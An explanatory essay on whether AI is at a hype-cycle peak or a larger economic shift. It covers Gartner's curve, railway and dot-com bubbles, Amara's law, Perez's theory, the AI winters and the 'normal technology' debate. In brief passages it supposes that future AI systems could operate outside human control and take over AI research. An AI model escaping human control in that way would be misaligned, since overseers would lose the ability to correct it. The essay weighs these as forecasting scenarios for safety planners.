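# Is AI at the peak of a hype cycle or at the start of a larger shift, and what should safety planners do?

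## What do people mean by a hype cycle, a bubble and a larger shift?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as writing, solving problems or recognising what is in a picture. For most of its history it produced narrow tools. The present dispute is about general-purpose systems, which are single programs trained on enormous amounts of text, images and code that can answer questions, write software and work through tasks on a computer. They became a mass product after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By late 2025 ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, according to *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of planning scenarios from the UK's Government Office for Science.

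Some observers think enthusiasm for AI has run well ahead of what it can soon do, and expect disappointment. Others think the largest changes are still to come. Safety planners decide which precautions to take against harm from AI. They work at AI companies, governments, funding bodies and organisations that use AI, and they have to act before anyone knows who is right. Part of the disagreement is about terms. "Hype cycle" comes from market research, "bubble" from finance and "general-purpose technology" from economic history, and a person can be right about AI in one of these senses and wrong in another.

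### The hype cycle

The hype cycle is a picture of how expectations about a new technology rise, collapse and partly recover. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, came up with it in 1995, as Davidson recounts in *A model for picking technology winners?* (2009). Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, explain its five stages:

1. Technology trigger: a breakthrough, a public demonstration or even a press release brings publicity, usually when only laboratory prototypes exist.
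2. Peak of inflated expectations: press coverage swells, start-ups crowd in, and a few adventurous firms run pilots with first products that are expensive and hard to use.
3. Trough of disillusionment: the faults of those products come to light, some trials fail in public, and suppliers merge or close. Others keep improving what they sell.
4. Slope of enlightenment: a wider range of firms learns where the technology is useful, and second- and third-generation products appear. At the start of this stage often well under 5 per cent of the potential market has adopted it.
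5. Plateau of productivity: mainstream adoption takes off, typically once about 30 per cent of the intended users have the technology.

The vertical axis of the 2003 chart is visibility. In the explanation accompanying Gartner's *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), a Chinese-language hype cycle for AI, the axis is expectations. Neither measures what a technology can do, and Linden and Fenn treat performance and adoption as separate curves. Saying that AI is at the peak therefore describes people's attention or expectations. Linden and Fenn think the pattern recurs because people stay the same while technologies change. Gartner's analysts place each technology by consensus, and in the early stages they go more by the amount of hype than by maturity. They can also place the same technology at different points for different uses. In 2003 Linden and Fenn suggested that speech recognition might be climbing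 the slope in call centres while still in the trough on desktop computers.

Linden and Fenn listed AI among the "phoenix" technologies, which pass repeatedly through enthusiasm and disappointment, and wrote that science-fiction fascination with it ran far ahead of its real capabilities. That history is a fair reason to be suspicious of new excitement, but AI may not follow the same pattern this time, and researchers dispute whether most technologies follow the hype-cycle curve at all.

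### Bubbles and larger shifts

In a bubble, asset prices and investment are higher than later earnings will justify, whether or not the technology works. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) gives this as one of two common definitions. Under the other, a bubble occurs when people invest because they fear missing out or hope to sell to a greater fool. The definition based on earnings is more useful here, though nobody can be sure it applies until the earnings come in or fail to.

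A "larger shift" usually means that AI will turn out to be a general-purpose technology, one that people use across the whole economy and that prompts further inventions, as steam power and electricity did. Such technologies have their effects through diffusion, which is their spread into everyday use along with the changes in work and institutions that this requires. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) contrasts this with a more drastic idea, in which AI systems improve themselves in a feedback loop, too fast for laws and standards to catch up as they normally would. Someone who forecasts "a revolution" may mean either. Makrehchi thinks that most present uses of AI fit the older pattern and that the more drastic change remains possible at the extreme.

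### Four things that "AI is overhyped" can mean

People who say AI is overhyped may be talking about products, prices, capability (what an AI system can do when tested) or eventual effects. Each claim needs different evidence, and each has been true of some past technology that went on to succeed in another respect.

| Claim | What would settle it | A case where it held | What happened all the same |
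|---|---|---|---|
| Today's products disappoint buyers | The results buyers get | Steam locomotives around 1814 | Railways remade transport |
| The assets are overpriced | Later earnings | British railway shares in 1845 | The lines opened and carried traffic |
| Capability growth is about to stall | Test results over several years | The speed of passenger aircraft around 1960 | Flying became ordinary travel |
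| The eventual effects will be modest | Changes in output, work and institutions | The fax machine | It worked, and offices bought it |

By 1814, when George Stephenson began building his first locomotive, most people had dismissed the idea as impractical, Ridley writes in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*. Passenger planes got faster from 1930 to 1960, then their speed levelled off at about 500 knots, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI that more than 100 experts helped to shape.

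Railways are the best-documented case of a technology that was both overpriced and transformative. British railway investment rose from 5 to 13 per cent of national output between 1844 and 1847, then fell by half, according to The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts*. In the peak year it was about £44 million, close to the government's whole budget of about £50 million, according to Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). The novelist Charlotte Brontë held railway shares originally priced at £50, which rose to £120 and had fallen to £20 by the end of 1849. Companies still finished many of the lines, because they had already spent so much that a small return was better than none. In 1855 The Economist called the railways an honour to the country mechanically, but added that "commercially, they are great failures".

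This can happen because rivals copy a new technology that works, prices fall and most of the gain goes to customers. Harford cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating companies in the United States kept 3.7 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. If AI is anything like that, it could do a great deal for society and still ruin many of its investors. Even so, bubbles aren't a good way to build things. The historian William Quinn told Harford that funding by mania left Britain with a badly designed network, which has given the country trouble ever since.

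The internet followed the same pattern. Around 2000, telephone companies spent on the order of $100 billion on long-distance fibre-optic cable in the United States, far more cable than traffic then needed, and Odlyzko ranks this as one of the two biggest real investment disasters of the period. Yet the economist Paul Krugman, whom Ridley quotes, was wrong to predict in 1998 that by about 2005 the internet's economic impact would prove no greater than the fax machine's. People who doubted internet share prices in 1999 were right, but those who concluded from the same doubts that the internet itself would matter little were wrong.

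A crash does not prove there was a bubble either. Share prices also collapsed after an earlier British railway boom, in the mid-1830s, but Odlyzko finds that the projects begun during that boom succeeded a few years later and that investors came to see the collapse as premature. The projects' success then encouraged the much worse mania of the 1840s.

The four claims are logically independent, but one coming true can help make another true. Bengio and colleagues list a large fall in AI investment among the things that could halt capability growth. A crash in share prices might therefore make the third claim true by reducing investment, even if the technology itself had not reached a limit.

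### Amara's law

Many people answer the hype question with a maxim from Roy Amara, who headed the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation. He observed that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the wording to 1978. It also quotes a similar "modern maxim" that the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider recorded in 1965, in which the short run is one year and the long run is five or ten. Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara, told Ridley that the idea was older still, and that Amara considered it an observation and was uncomfortable hearing it called his law.

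Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), a column on technology markets, gives a sensible economic explanation of why people expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run. In the short run, they overlook friction. A product that works in the laboratory still has to get through purchasing departments, training, old software and the habits of its users. In the long run, they fail to foresee what many small adaptations add up to. Digital music shows both errors. The MP3 format solved the technical problem of moving songs across a network, but there were no licences or workable ways to pay. During the years of lawsuits over the file-sharing service Napster, an observer could reasonably have concluded that the technology had been a false alarm. Two decades later, streaming had reorganised how the industry makes, sells and distributes music.

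Still, Amara's law is an aphorism, not a finding. Amara didn't say how to measure "effect" or how long the short run and the long run last. People usually illustrate the law with technologies that succeeded, leaving out those that disappointed early and never recovered, so applying it to AI assumes that AI belongs with the railways and the internet. Ridley guesses that expectations become accurate after about 15 years, but for AI that date depends on the starting point. Counting from ChatGPT gives 2037, while counting from the first neural networks, the kind of program behind today's systems, gives a date several decades ago. The law also doesn't cover share prices or whether capability will keep growing.

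### Three points at which AI could be said to arrive

Forecasters also disagree because they are predicting the dates of different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, separates three stages. The first is capability, when a system able to do something exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when widely used products and ways of working include that ability. The third is the transformation of society, which begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, security or relations between states are large enough to measure.

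In American manufacturing, productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same lag for AI, since suppliers can deliver software over the internet almost at once and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Delays also vary by trade. Bengio and colleagues report that programmers were widely using coding assistants within one to four years of release, while medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need three to five more years for approval, training and integration into hospital routine.

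Two forecasts that seem to clash may therefore both be correct. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who expects AI with broadly human abilities by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. The stage that matters depends on the decision. They argue that policy on jobs and education can wait for observed changes in the economy, but that safety and security measures should follow capability, because a dangerous ability can do damage long before most people have access to it.

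### Four trajectories to 2030

How AI capability will develop is the most open question. Bengio and colleagues set out four trajectories to 2030 and treat all of them as plausible. The trajectories come from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

On the first trajectory, progress reaches a plateau, as aircraft speed did. Gartner's chart uses "plateau" in a more positive sense, for the stage of success. On this trajectory, AI in 2030 quickly does tasks that take a person hours, but it makes things up, loses track during longer work and needs a human to check it. The cause might be diminishing returns from larger systems, a shortage of computing power, a lack of new ideas or investors pulling out.

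If progress slows but does not stop, AI becomes a useful assistant that remembers relevant facts and corrects some of its own errors, but still cannot reliably learn new skills. Antibiotic discovery slowed in this way after moving fast from the 1940s to the 1960s, because researchers had used up the easy finds. If progress stays steady, AI systems complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer under general direction. Computer chips improved this steadily, doubling in power about every two years for five decades.

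In the acceleration scenario, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, pursues broad goals on its own and learns as it works. Part of the acceleration comes from using AI to do the research and engineering that produces better AI, which is called AI R&D automation. The precedent is DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020.

These scenarios start from the AI of 2025, and AI has improved since then. The Government Office for Science cites tests by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. In those tests, the length of software task that leading systems complete about half the time rose from about 4 minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. If progress plateaued today, AI systems would be stronger than those in the OECD paper's plateau scenario. The British scenarios, published in June 2026, include three trajectories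 for progress (slowed, continued and taken off) but no complete halt. They include two versions of the slowed trajectory. In one, security measures contain most harms and few people lose their jobs. In the other, capability grows just as slowly, but people adopt AI widely, many lose their jobs and security measures struggle to keep up.

The pace of AI progress matters to safety planners because it affects how much time they have and which harms come first. If progress stalls or slows, the nearest dangers are fraud, cyberattacks and errors in software people depend on, caused by systems much like those already in use. These harms can be serious, as the Government Office for Science stresses, but a government has time to watch what happens, try a rule and amend it. If progress stays steady or accelerates, planners must prepare sooner for AI that could help a novice make a biological weapon,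 for systems that operate outside human control and for the loss of whole categories of work. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Faster progress makes the dilemma worse. If each advance speeds up the research behind the next, they write, decades of progress could happen in years, and a law that took three years to pass would then apply to systems its drafters had never seen.

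## Does the hype cycle predict what happens to a technology?

Several researchers have checked Gartner's old charts and found that most technologies do not go through the hype cycle's five stages in order. The cycle is therefore unreliable as a forecast, though people often use it as one. They reason that if generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) is now in the trough, the slope and the plateau come next, and anyone who waits out the disappointment will do well.

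### Tests against the record

Steinert and Leifer (2010) made an early check of Gartner's charts for energy companies in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*. They compared the charts from 2003 to 2009 to see how Gartner had treated the 46 technologies on them. For three of these (tidal power, solar panels and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it), they also counted news articles and online searches to see whether attention matched the published curve. They strongly criticized Gartner's method and proposed that Gartner base its placements on an explicit mathematical model.

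The lack of a model is a serious gap because the curve combines a burst of excitement, which rises and falls, with the S-curve of a maturing technology, which improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The trough is the period when the excitement has gone and the technology is not yet good enough to make up for it. Excitement and technical performance have no common unit, so without a formula for combining them, nobody can work out how deep a trough should be or how long it should last.

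In their review *The hype cycle model* (2016), Dedehayir and Steinert looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own records and found inconsistencies there too. They thought peaks, disappointments and recoveries were still worth studying, though not necessarily with Gartner's model.

Michael Mullany, a technology investor, did a less formal review the same year. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), republished by Machine Learning Times, he looked back at Gartner's yearly chart of emerging technologies because he could find no existing retrospective. The technologies on the first chart, from 1995, turned out very differently. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became commonplace, while "emergent computing" vanished. Speech recognition looked nearly finished but took decades more.

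*Worth Reading* (2020), a post on a networking blog, summarises Mullany's conclusions, including that many technologies die and that others progress without attracting attention. He also found that major technologies went unnoticed even as they became mainstream. The smartphone, for example, appeared on the slope in 2006, apparently without having been at the peak. Omissions like this are worse than a few wrong placements for anyone using the chart as a warning system.

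The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data and its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption. Of those that fall into the trough, about six in ten do not recover. Cloud computing, solar power and social media grew more or less steadily, without a bust. Carbon nanotubes, 3D printers for the home and Web3 (a plan to rebuild the web around blockchains) attracted excitement, then lost it and have not recovered.

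These numbers are rough because they rest largely on placements that Gartner's analysts made by consensus. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that such "vibe-based data" cannot settle much. Six in ten could also be too high, since some technologies in the trough may recover later, as speech recognition did. Still, the estimate would have to be far off for the full cycle to be the norm.

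### What a place in the trough implies

By The Economist's figures, about 20 of every 100 breakthrough technologies complete the whole hype cycle. If four in ten of those that enter the trough climb out, and climbing out means reaching wide use, then about 50 would have entered the trough, of which 20 recovered and 30 did not. The other 50 would never have entered it.

A technology in the trough is therefore somewhat more likely to stay there than to recover, but four in ten do recover, so the trough is not proof of failure.

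Even the 40 per cent figure does not show whether being in the trough is good or bad news, because The Economist did not publish how the 50 technologies outside it fared. If 20 of them reached wide use, a technology would have the same chance inside the trough as outside it, and its position would not help predict its success. If 40 did, being in the trough would be a bad sign, though far from conclusive.

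For generative AI, user numbers are better evidence than its position on the hype cycle. By late 2025, more than a tenth of everyone online used ChatGPT each week, far more than the adoption Linden and Fenn expect at the start of the slope. Anyone starting from a 40 per cent chance of recovery should raise it a good deal on the user numbers alone.

### Gartner's defence

Gartner sells the chart mainly as a tool for timing purchases. It tells clients that the chart helps them avoid adopting too early, giving up too soon, adopting too late and hanging on too long. Gartner suggests that a company that accepts that risky investments don't always pay off might adopt early, while a more moderate one would want a sound analysis of costs and benefits first. Gartner also estimates how many years each technology needs to reach the plateau and labels those it expects to become obsolete before then,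 so it does not promise that every technology in the trough will recover.

This is a reasonable defence of part of the chart. A company choosing a supplier can use an informed opinion that enthusiasm has outrun results, because that is a judgement about the present. But the company cannot know it is giving up too soon unless it knows the technology will eventually succeed, and the record gives little reason to think the curve can predict that. The estimates of years to maturity are a different forecast, which researchers would have to test separately.

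Safety planners also have less control than buyers over when AI affects them. A hospital can wait for AI tools to improve before buying them, but it can't delay criminals' use of AI to attack its computers.

### How opinion alone can produce the curve

Akiyama, Long and Yoshida show in *Mirage of maturity* (2026) that social dynamics alone can generate the entire hype curve, including the recovery after the slump, regardless of how mature or widespread the technology is. A recovery in expectations therefore does not by itself show that the technology has matured.

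A toy calculation, much simpler than any published model, shows how this is possible:

1. Fix the technology's real quality at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and never change it.
2. Start everyone's expectations at 0.
3. Each month, as people hear from users, they close 30 per cent of the gap between what they expect and 50.
4. They also follow the crowd, so they repeat 70 per cent of the previous month's change, whether it went up or down.

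If E(t) is the expectation in month t, the rule is:

E(t+1) = E(t) + 0.3 × [50 − E(t)] + 0.7 × [E(t) − E(t−1)]

Expectations reach 15 in the first month, 36 in the second and 55 in the third. By then they are already too high, but they are rising fast and people are still copying the rise, so they climb to a peak of 70 in month five. Then bad reports start to pull expectations down, people copy the fall, and expectations drop to 43 in month ten, which is lower than the technology warrants. They then recover and settle around 50. An observer would see a peak, a trough, a slope and a plateau, even though the technology stayed the same throughout.

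Published models add more realistic detail. *Opinion formation dynamics* (2018) separates the hype cycle into expectations, which come from social interaction, and the technology's actual performance. It simulates only the expectations, to study how unmet ones can set off a swift, collective loss of faith. *Modeling Hype* (2026) simulates both expectations and performance. In its model, people adjust their expectations to the performance they perceive, while the media amplify those expectations. Adoption affects how much suppliers reinvest, which affects how fast the technology improves, with smaller gains as it nears a limit. Preliminary simulations of this model also show expectations overshooting.

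A model in which the technology improves and one in which it doesn't can therefore produce similar curves, so nobody can tell from the shape of public opinion whether a technology is improving. This doesn't prove that real technologies recover through fashion alone. *Modeling Hype* also describes how a slump in opinion could slow a technology down, since suppliers who lose customers may reinvest less.

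### Where Gartner has placed AI

AI is a good test of the hype cycle because Gartner has tracked it closely and other people have measured what it can do. Gartner noticed generative AI early, adding it to the emerging-technologies chart in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). Generative AI had reached the peak by 2023, according to *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner's AI hype* by Pragmatic Coders, a software company. It has since fallen on the chart, while AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, have risen.

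| Gartner's charts | Generative AI | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | At the peak | |
| August 2024 | Past the peak, heading into the trough | |
| August 2025 | In the trough | Among the two fastest risers |
| 2026 | Applications such as coding assistants on the slope | At the peak |

The 2025 positions come from BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025). For 2026, Digital Today, a Korean news outlet, reported in May that Gartner had assessed 30 generative AI technologies and put none of them on the plateau. Coding assistants, video generators and document summarisers were climbing the slope. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* puts agents at the peak because companies' plans for them far exceed what they have deployed.

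Over the same period AI became much more capable. The length of software task that leading systems could manage in METR's tests grew 180-fold between March 2024 and February 2026. For most of those two years, Gartner placed generative AI in the trough or on its way there. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, within a month of the August 2024 chart. Also that August, The Economist suggested that "easy come, easy go" was a better guide to AI's future than the hype cycle, but AI has not gone away.

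Gartner's chart tracks expectations, and many buyers were disappointed. BigDATAwire reports that in 2025 fewer than 30 per cent of AI leaders in companies thought their chief executives were satisfied with the results. So the placements may well have been accurate, but anyone who took "in the trough" to mean that the technology had stopped improving would have been badly wrong.

The labels also make the charts hard to interpret. Most of today's AI agents are generative AI models connected to tools and set to work through a task step by step. When Gartner puts generative AI in the trough and agents near the peak, it is largely describing two ways of selling the same models. AI as a whole therefore has no single position on these charts, and a technology that recovers under a new name can look like a failed technology followed by a new craze.

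Technologies also leave the charts or move backwards along them. BigDATAwire noted that in 2025 Gartner dropped generative AI and a category of tools for managing AI's trust, risk and security from its emerging-technologies chart. The same month, Gartner (2025) listed those tools as one of the two innovations dominating the peak of its separate AI chart. Artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, moved backwards on the emerging-technologies chart, although the cycle's five stages are supposed to run in one direction.

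Gartner (2026) published its latest AI hype cycle in October and commented that concerns about generative AI had moved from what the models can do to how reliable the applications are and whether they pay. These concerns fit the first of the four meanings of "overhyped", the one about products. Gartner also expects companies to cancel more than 40 per cent of their agent projects by the end of 2027. If they do, agents will probably enter the trough too. The last two years suggest that planners should not take a fall into the trough as a sign that AI has stopped improving.

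### The AI winters

AI has been through longer and deeper disappointments, which researchers call AI winters. In the 1960s, people were very excited about programs such as ELIZA, an early chatbot that turned users' statements into questions. Results fell short of the promises. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review for Britain's science funders, and public funding for AI shrank in Britain and the United States.

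Interest returned around 1980 with expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Companies bought them, often with specialized computers to run them. The rules were expensive to maintain and failed in cases their writers had not foreseen, while ordinary computers became good enough to replace the specialized ones. The market collapsed in the late 1980s, and the second AI winter lasted into the 1990s. The later revival came mainly from neural networks, an approach dating from the 1940s and 1950s that began to win image-recognition contests decisively in 2012.

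Whether AI recovered from its winters depends on whether one follows the whole field or a particular technology. The field recovered twice, but expert systems never regained their old standing, and a company that kept its special computers in 1988 would have waited for a recovery that never came. The Economist counts the winters as evidence against the hype cycle, because AI went through boom and despair for decades without reaching the cycle's final stage.

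The two AI winters are only a partial guide to the present. People then, as now, saw impressive demonstrations and assumed that further progress would come quickly, and research depended on funders who could withdraw. But in both winters the leading methods had run into technical limits and few people used the products. In 2024 and 2025, buyers grew disappointed while the systems were improving fast and hundreds of millions of people were using them. A new winter would probably require either a technical limit that has not yet appeared or a funding cut large enough to hold back research. The earlier winters show that AI can suffer such setbacks, but two cases give us almost no basis for predicting when another might happen.

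### Perez's alternative

Some people who invoke the hype cycle mean a different pattern. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom The Economist quotes, expects AI to bring a vast build-out of infrastructure, then a huge bust, then a slow revival as people work out how to use it. This pattern is closer to the economist Carlota Perez's theory in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002).

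Perez describes five technological revolutions since the 1770s. They began with mechanised cotton mills, then railways and steam, then steel and electricity, then oil and the car, then computers and telecommunications. Each took roughly half a century to spread, in three steps:

1. Installation: financiers pour money into the new technology and build its infrastructure, usually ending in a frenzy in which share prices lose touch with earnings.
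2. Turning point: prices crash, and a period of recession and political argument follows. Governments write new rules, and institutions begin to adapt.
3. Deployment: established producers take over the lead from financiers, and the technology spreads through the whole economy until it matures.

Perez follows clusters of technologies across an economy, whereas Gartner follows single products. The low point in her account is a financial crash, such as those after the railway and dot-com booms. Recovery depends on what governments and institutions do, so a country that handles the turning point badly may wait a long time for the benefits. She also explains why an overpriced technology can go on to remake an economy, while Gartner only asserts that it can.

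Perez's pattern is weak as a forecast, though. It rests on only five cases, which she selected and dated in hindsight, and its stages can stretch by decades. Its forecast for AI also depends on whether AI counts as a new revolution. If AI is the start of a sixth revolution, the present investment boom looks like the installation stage, with a crash and then several decades of deployment ahead. But Perez argued in 2024 that AI is a major development within the computer revolution, whose installation stage ended with the dot-com crash. On that view, AI is part of the deployment of a technology that is already half a century old, and the pattern does not require another crash before the benefits spread.

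## Why do informed people disagree about where AI stands?

History doesn't settle the question, so people who follow AI closely base their arguments on how the technology works and how societies adopt it. Three positions dominate the public debate. Critics of AI hype think the industry is promising more than its products can deliver. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton University computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. In the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research and transform the world within years.

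All three camps see the same product launches and test results. They part ways over a handful of premises.

### The critics of hype

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the case against the industry at book length in *The AI Con* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "Artificial intelligence" is a marketing label. It covers many unrelated technologies and makes all of them sound cleverer than they are.
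2. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, put together likely sequences of words. They don't understand the words, and readers supply the meaning.
3. Predictions that such machines will save or destroy humanity are therefore fantasies.
4. The fantasies help companies to raise money, replace workers with worse services and put off regulation.

The second premise goes back to a thought experiment that Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of them. Its small talk is convincing. But when the other islander meets a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice, because it has only encountered messages, never sticks or bears.

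Today's systems can do a lot that the octopus couldn't. Developers still begin by training them to predict text, but then train them by trial and error on tasks whose results a computer can check, and connect them to tools that return the results of their actions. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), AI has recently constructed a proof about the equations that describe how fluids flow, and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. It has also generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check. A valid proof can't be explained away as a generous reader finding meaning in empty text, because its validity doesn't depend on who reads it. Language models may still lack understanding in some sense, but if so, this limits them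 much less than the octopus story suggests.

But the fourth premise doesn't depend on the second. A company can use a capable system to make jobs worse or hold off regulators, probably more easily than it could with a useless one.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has a more specific technical complaint. Since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he has argued that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples and fail unpredictably on others. He thinks larger models make these errors rarer without removing the cause, and that reliable AI also needs explicit rules, symbols and a model of how the world works. In 2022 he published an article titled "Deep learning is hitting a wall". AI then improved a great deal. He attributes much of the improvement to attaching language models to code and other symbolic tools, the kind of hybrid he had recommended. This explanation has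 some merit, but it supports his opponents. If hybrids work and companies are already building them, the weaknesses of pure language models are no reason to expect AI as a whole to stall.

### Who gains from hype and from alarm

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) develops the argument about money and power further. Ordinary hype is short-lived because customers soon find out whether a company has delivered. The paper uses "deep hype" to mean promises to transform civilisation at some unspecified date. Nobody can check such promises now, so they can hold investors' attention for much longer. They can also outlast disappointment because the goal is vague. Everyone can tell when a company has failed to make insulin, but a company pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) can redefine its goal.

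Belsunces Gonçalves attributes much of this to venture capitalists, who back companies with no profits because of a story about the future. When they also present themselves as guardians of humanity's survival, democratic regulation starts to look like an obstacle. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) make a related complaint in *AI as Social Technology* that writers on AGI treat it less as a technology than as a philosopher's stone that will do away with every awkward human institution.

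These are good reasons to discount a promise that has no date or test. They apply less well to *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo and colleagues, which describes events month by month and can therefore be clearly shown to be wrong.

Warnings about AI can also help sell it. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a product and turns them into warnings. On this view, an essay about AI enslaving humanity is free advertising, because it presents AI as powerful. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) describes a much duller reality, in which people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

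AI companies stand to gain from warnings about AI. Saying that a product could endanger the world can make it sound worth investing in, governments want to consult its makers, and a large company can afford to comply with rules that would put a small one out of business. Safety organisations need donors who take the danger seriously, and hype critics have books to sell and audiences to keep. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, described a "reluctant view" that AI will soon do AI research from end to end, and put the chance of this happening without human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* called the estimate "a new source of existential dread". Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be worth more if investors agreed with him.

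Still, some people raise the alarm at their own expense. When Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost his family most of its wealth. That is decent evidence that he believes his forecasts, but neither his refusal nor Clark's shareholding is evidence of whether either man is right.

### AI as normal technology

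By "normal" Narayanan and Kapoor don't mean dull or harmless. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and reason in four steps:

1. A technology affects society through a chain of events. Someone invents a method, someone turns it into products, people start using the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits change to suit them.
2. Each stage has its own speed limits.
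3. Most of the limits on the later stages lie outside the AI system, in people and institutions, so a cleverer system can't remove them.
4. The transformation will therefore take decades, even if capability grows fast.

Narayanan gave the World Bank a version of the chain with software as the example:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
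| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of how much it helps users | A system that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and risky uses need testing |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Adaptation takes longest. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) used factories to explain why. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first tried replacing the engine with an electric generator, which did not work. They succeeded when they took power to wherever a machine needed it and rearranged the whole building around an assembly line. That took about 40 years and required new ways of training and hiring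 workers. Narayanan thinks adaptation to AI has hardly begun, even in software.

Unreliability also slows adoption. An AI agent that scores 70 per cent on a typical test may succeed every time on 70 per cent of the tasks, or it may fail at random 30 per cent of the time on any of them. A company can use the first agent by giving it only the tasks it can do, but the second is nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

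Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the real world limits how fast AI can learn. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, since better driving lets them onto more roads, where they collect more data. But that loop took more than two decades, because it wasn't safe to let them drive everywhere at once. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It concludes that the cars improved slowly because today's AI needs far more examples than people do, and that future AI may not. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has already spent sixteen years moving around in the world, but it does show that learning to drive doesn't have to take two decades.

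Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capability keeps advancing rapidly. Their thesis is easy to mistake for a prediction that AI will stop improving. Interest in it surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) told these new supporters that they had probably misunderstood it. Most AI news, including weak releases and breakthroughs, has no bearing on whether the thesis is right. The relevant evidence is about who uses AI, what they use it for, and what changes as a result.

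The AI Futures Project's main answer on diffusion is that the boldest users set the pace, not the most careful. A chatbot is general and easy to talk to, so a doctor can ask it for a second opinion without the hospital buying or approving anything. *AI 2027* also requires quick adoption only by AI companies, governments and armed forces.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond that having access to AI is not the same as using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day. This argument works well for the economy at large but poorly for AI companies, which face little regulation and know the tools better than anybody. Adoption by these companies matters most to a forecast of accelerating research.

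*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, this doesn't show that AI is continuous with past technologies, because something without precedent could also arrive slowly. Watters (2026) objects from the opposite direction in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, pointing out that Narayanan and Kapoor's previous book was called *AI Snake Oil* and that calling AI normal is a very different rhetorical move.

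For safety planners, the most important objection comes from the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) found the case that AI is normal persuasive about jobs but not about danger. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter in May 2026 that their arguments about jobs and misuse are separate. The jobs argument rests on slow diffusion. The misuse argument can't, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adapt before doing harm. It rests on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how much society invests in resilience, its ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

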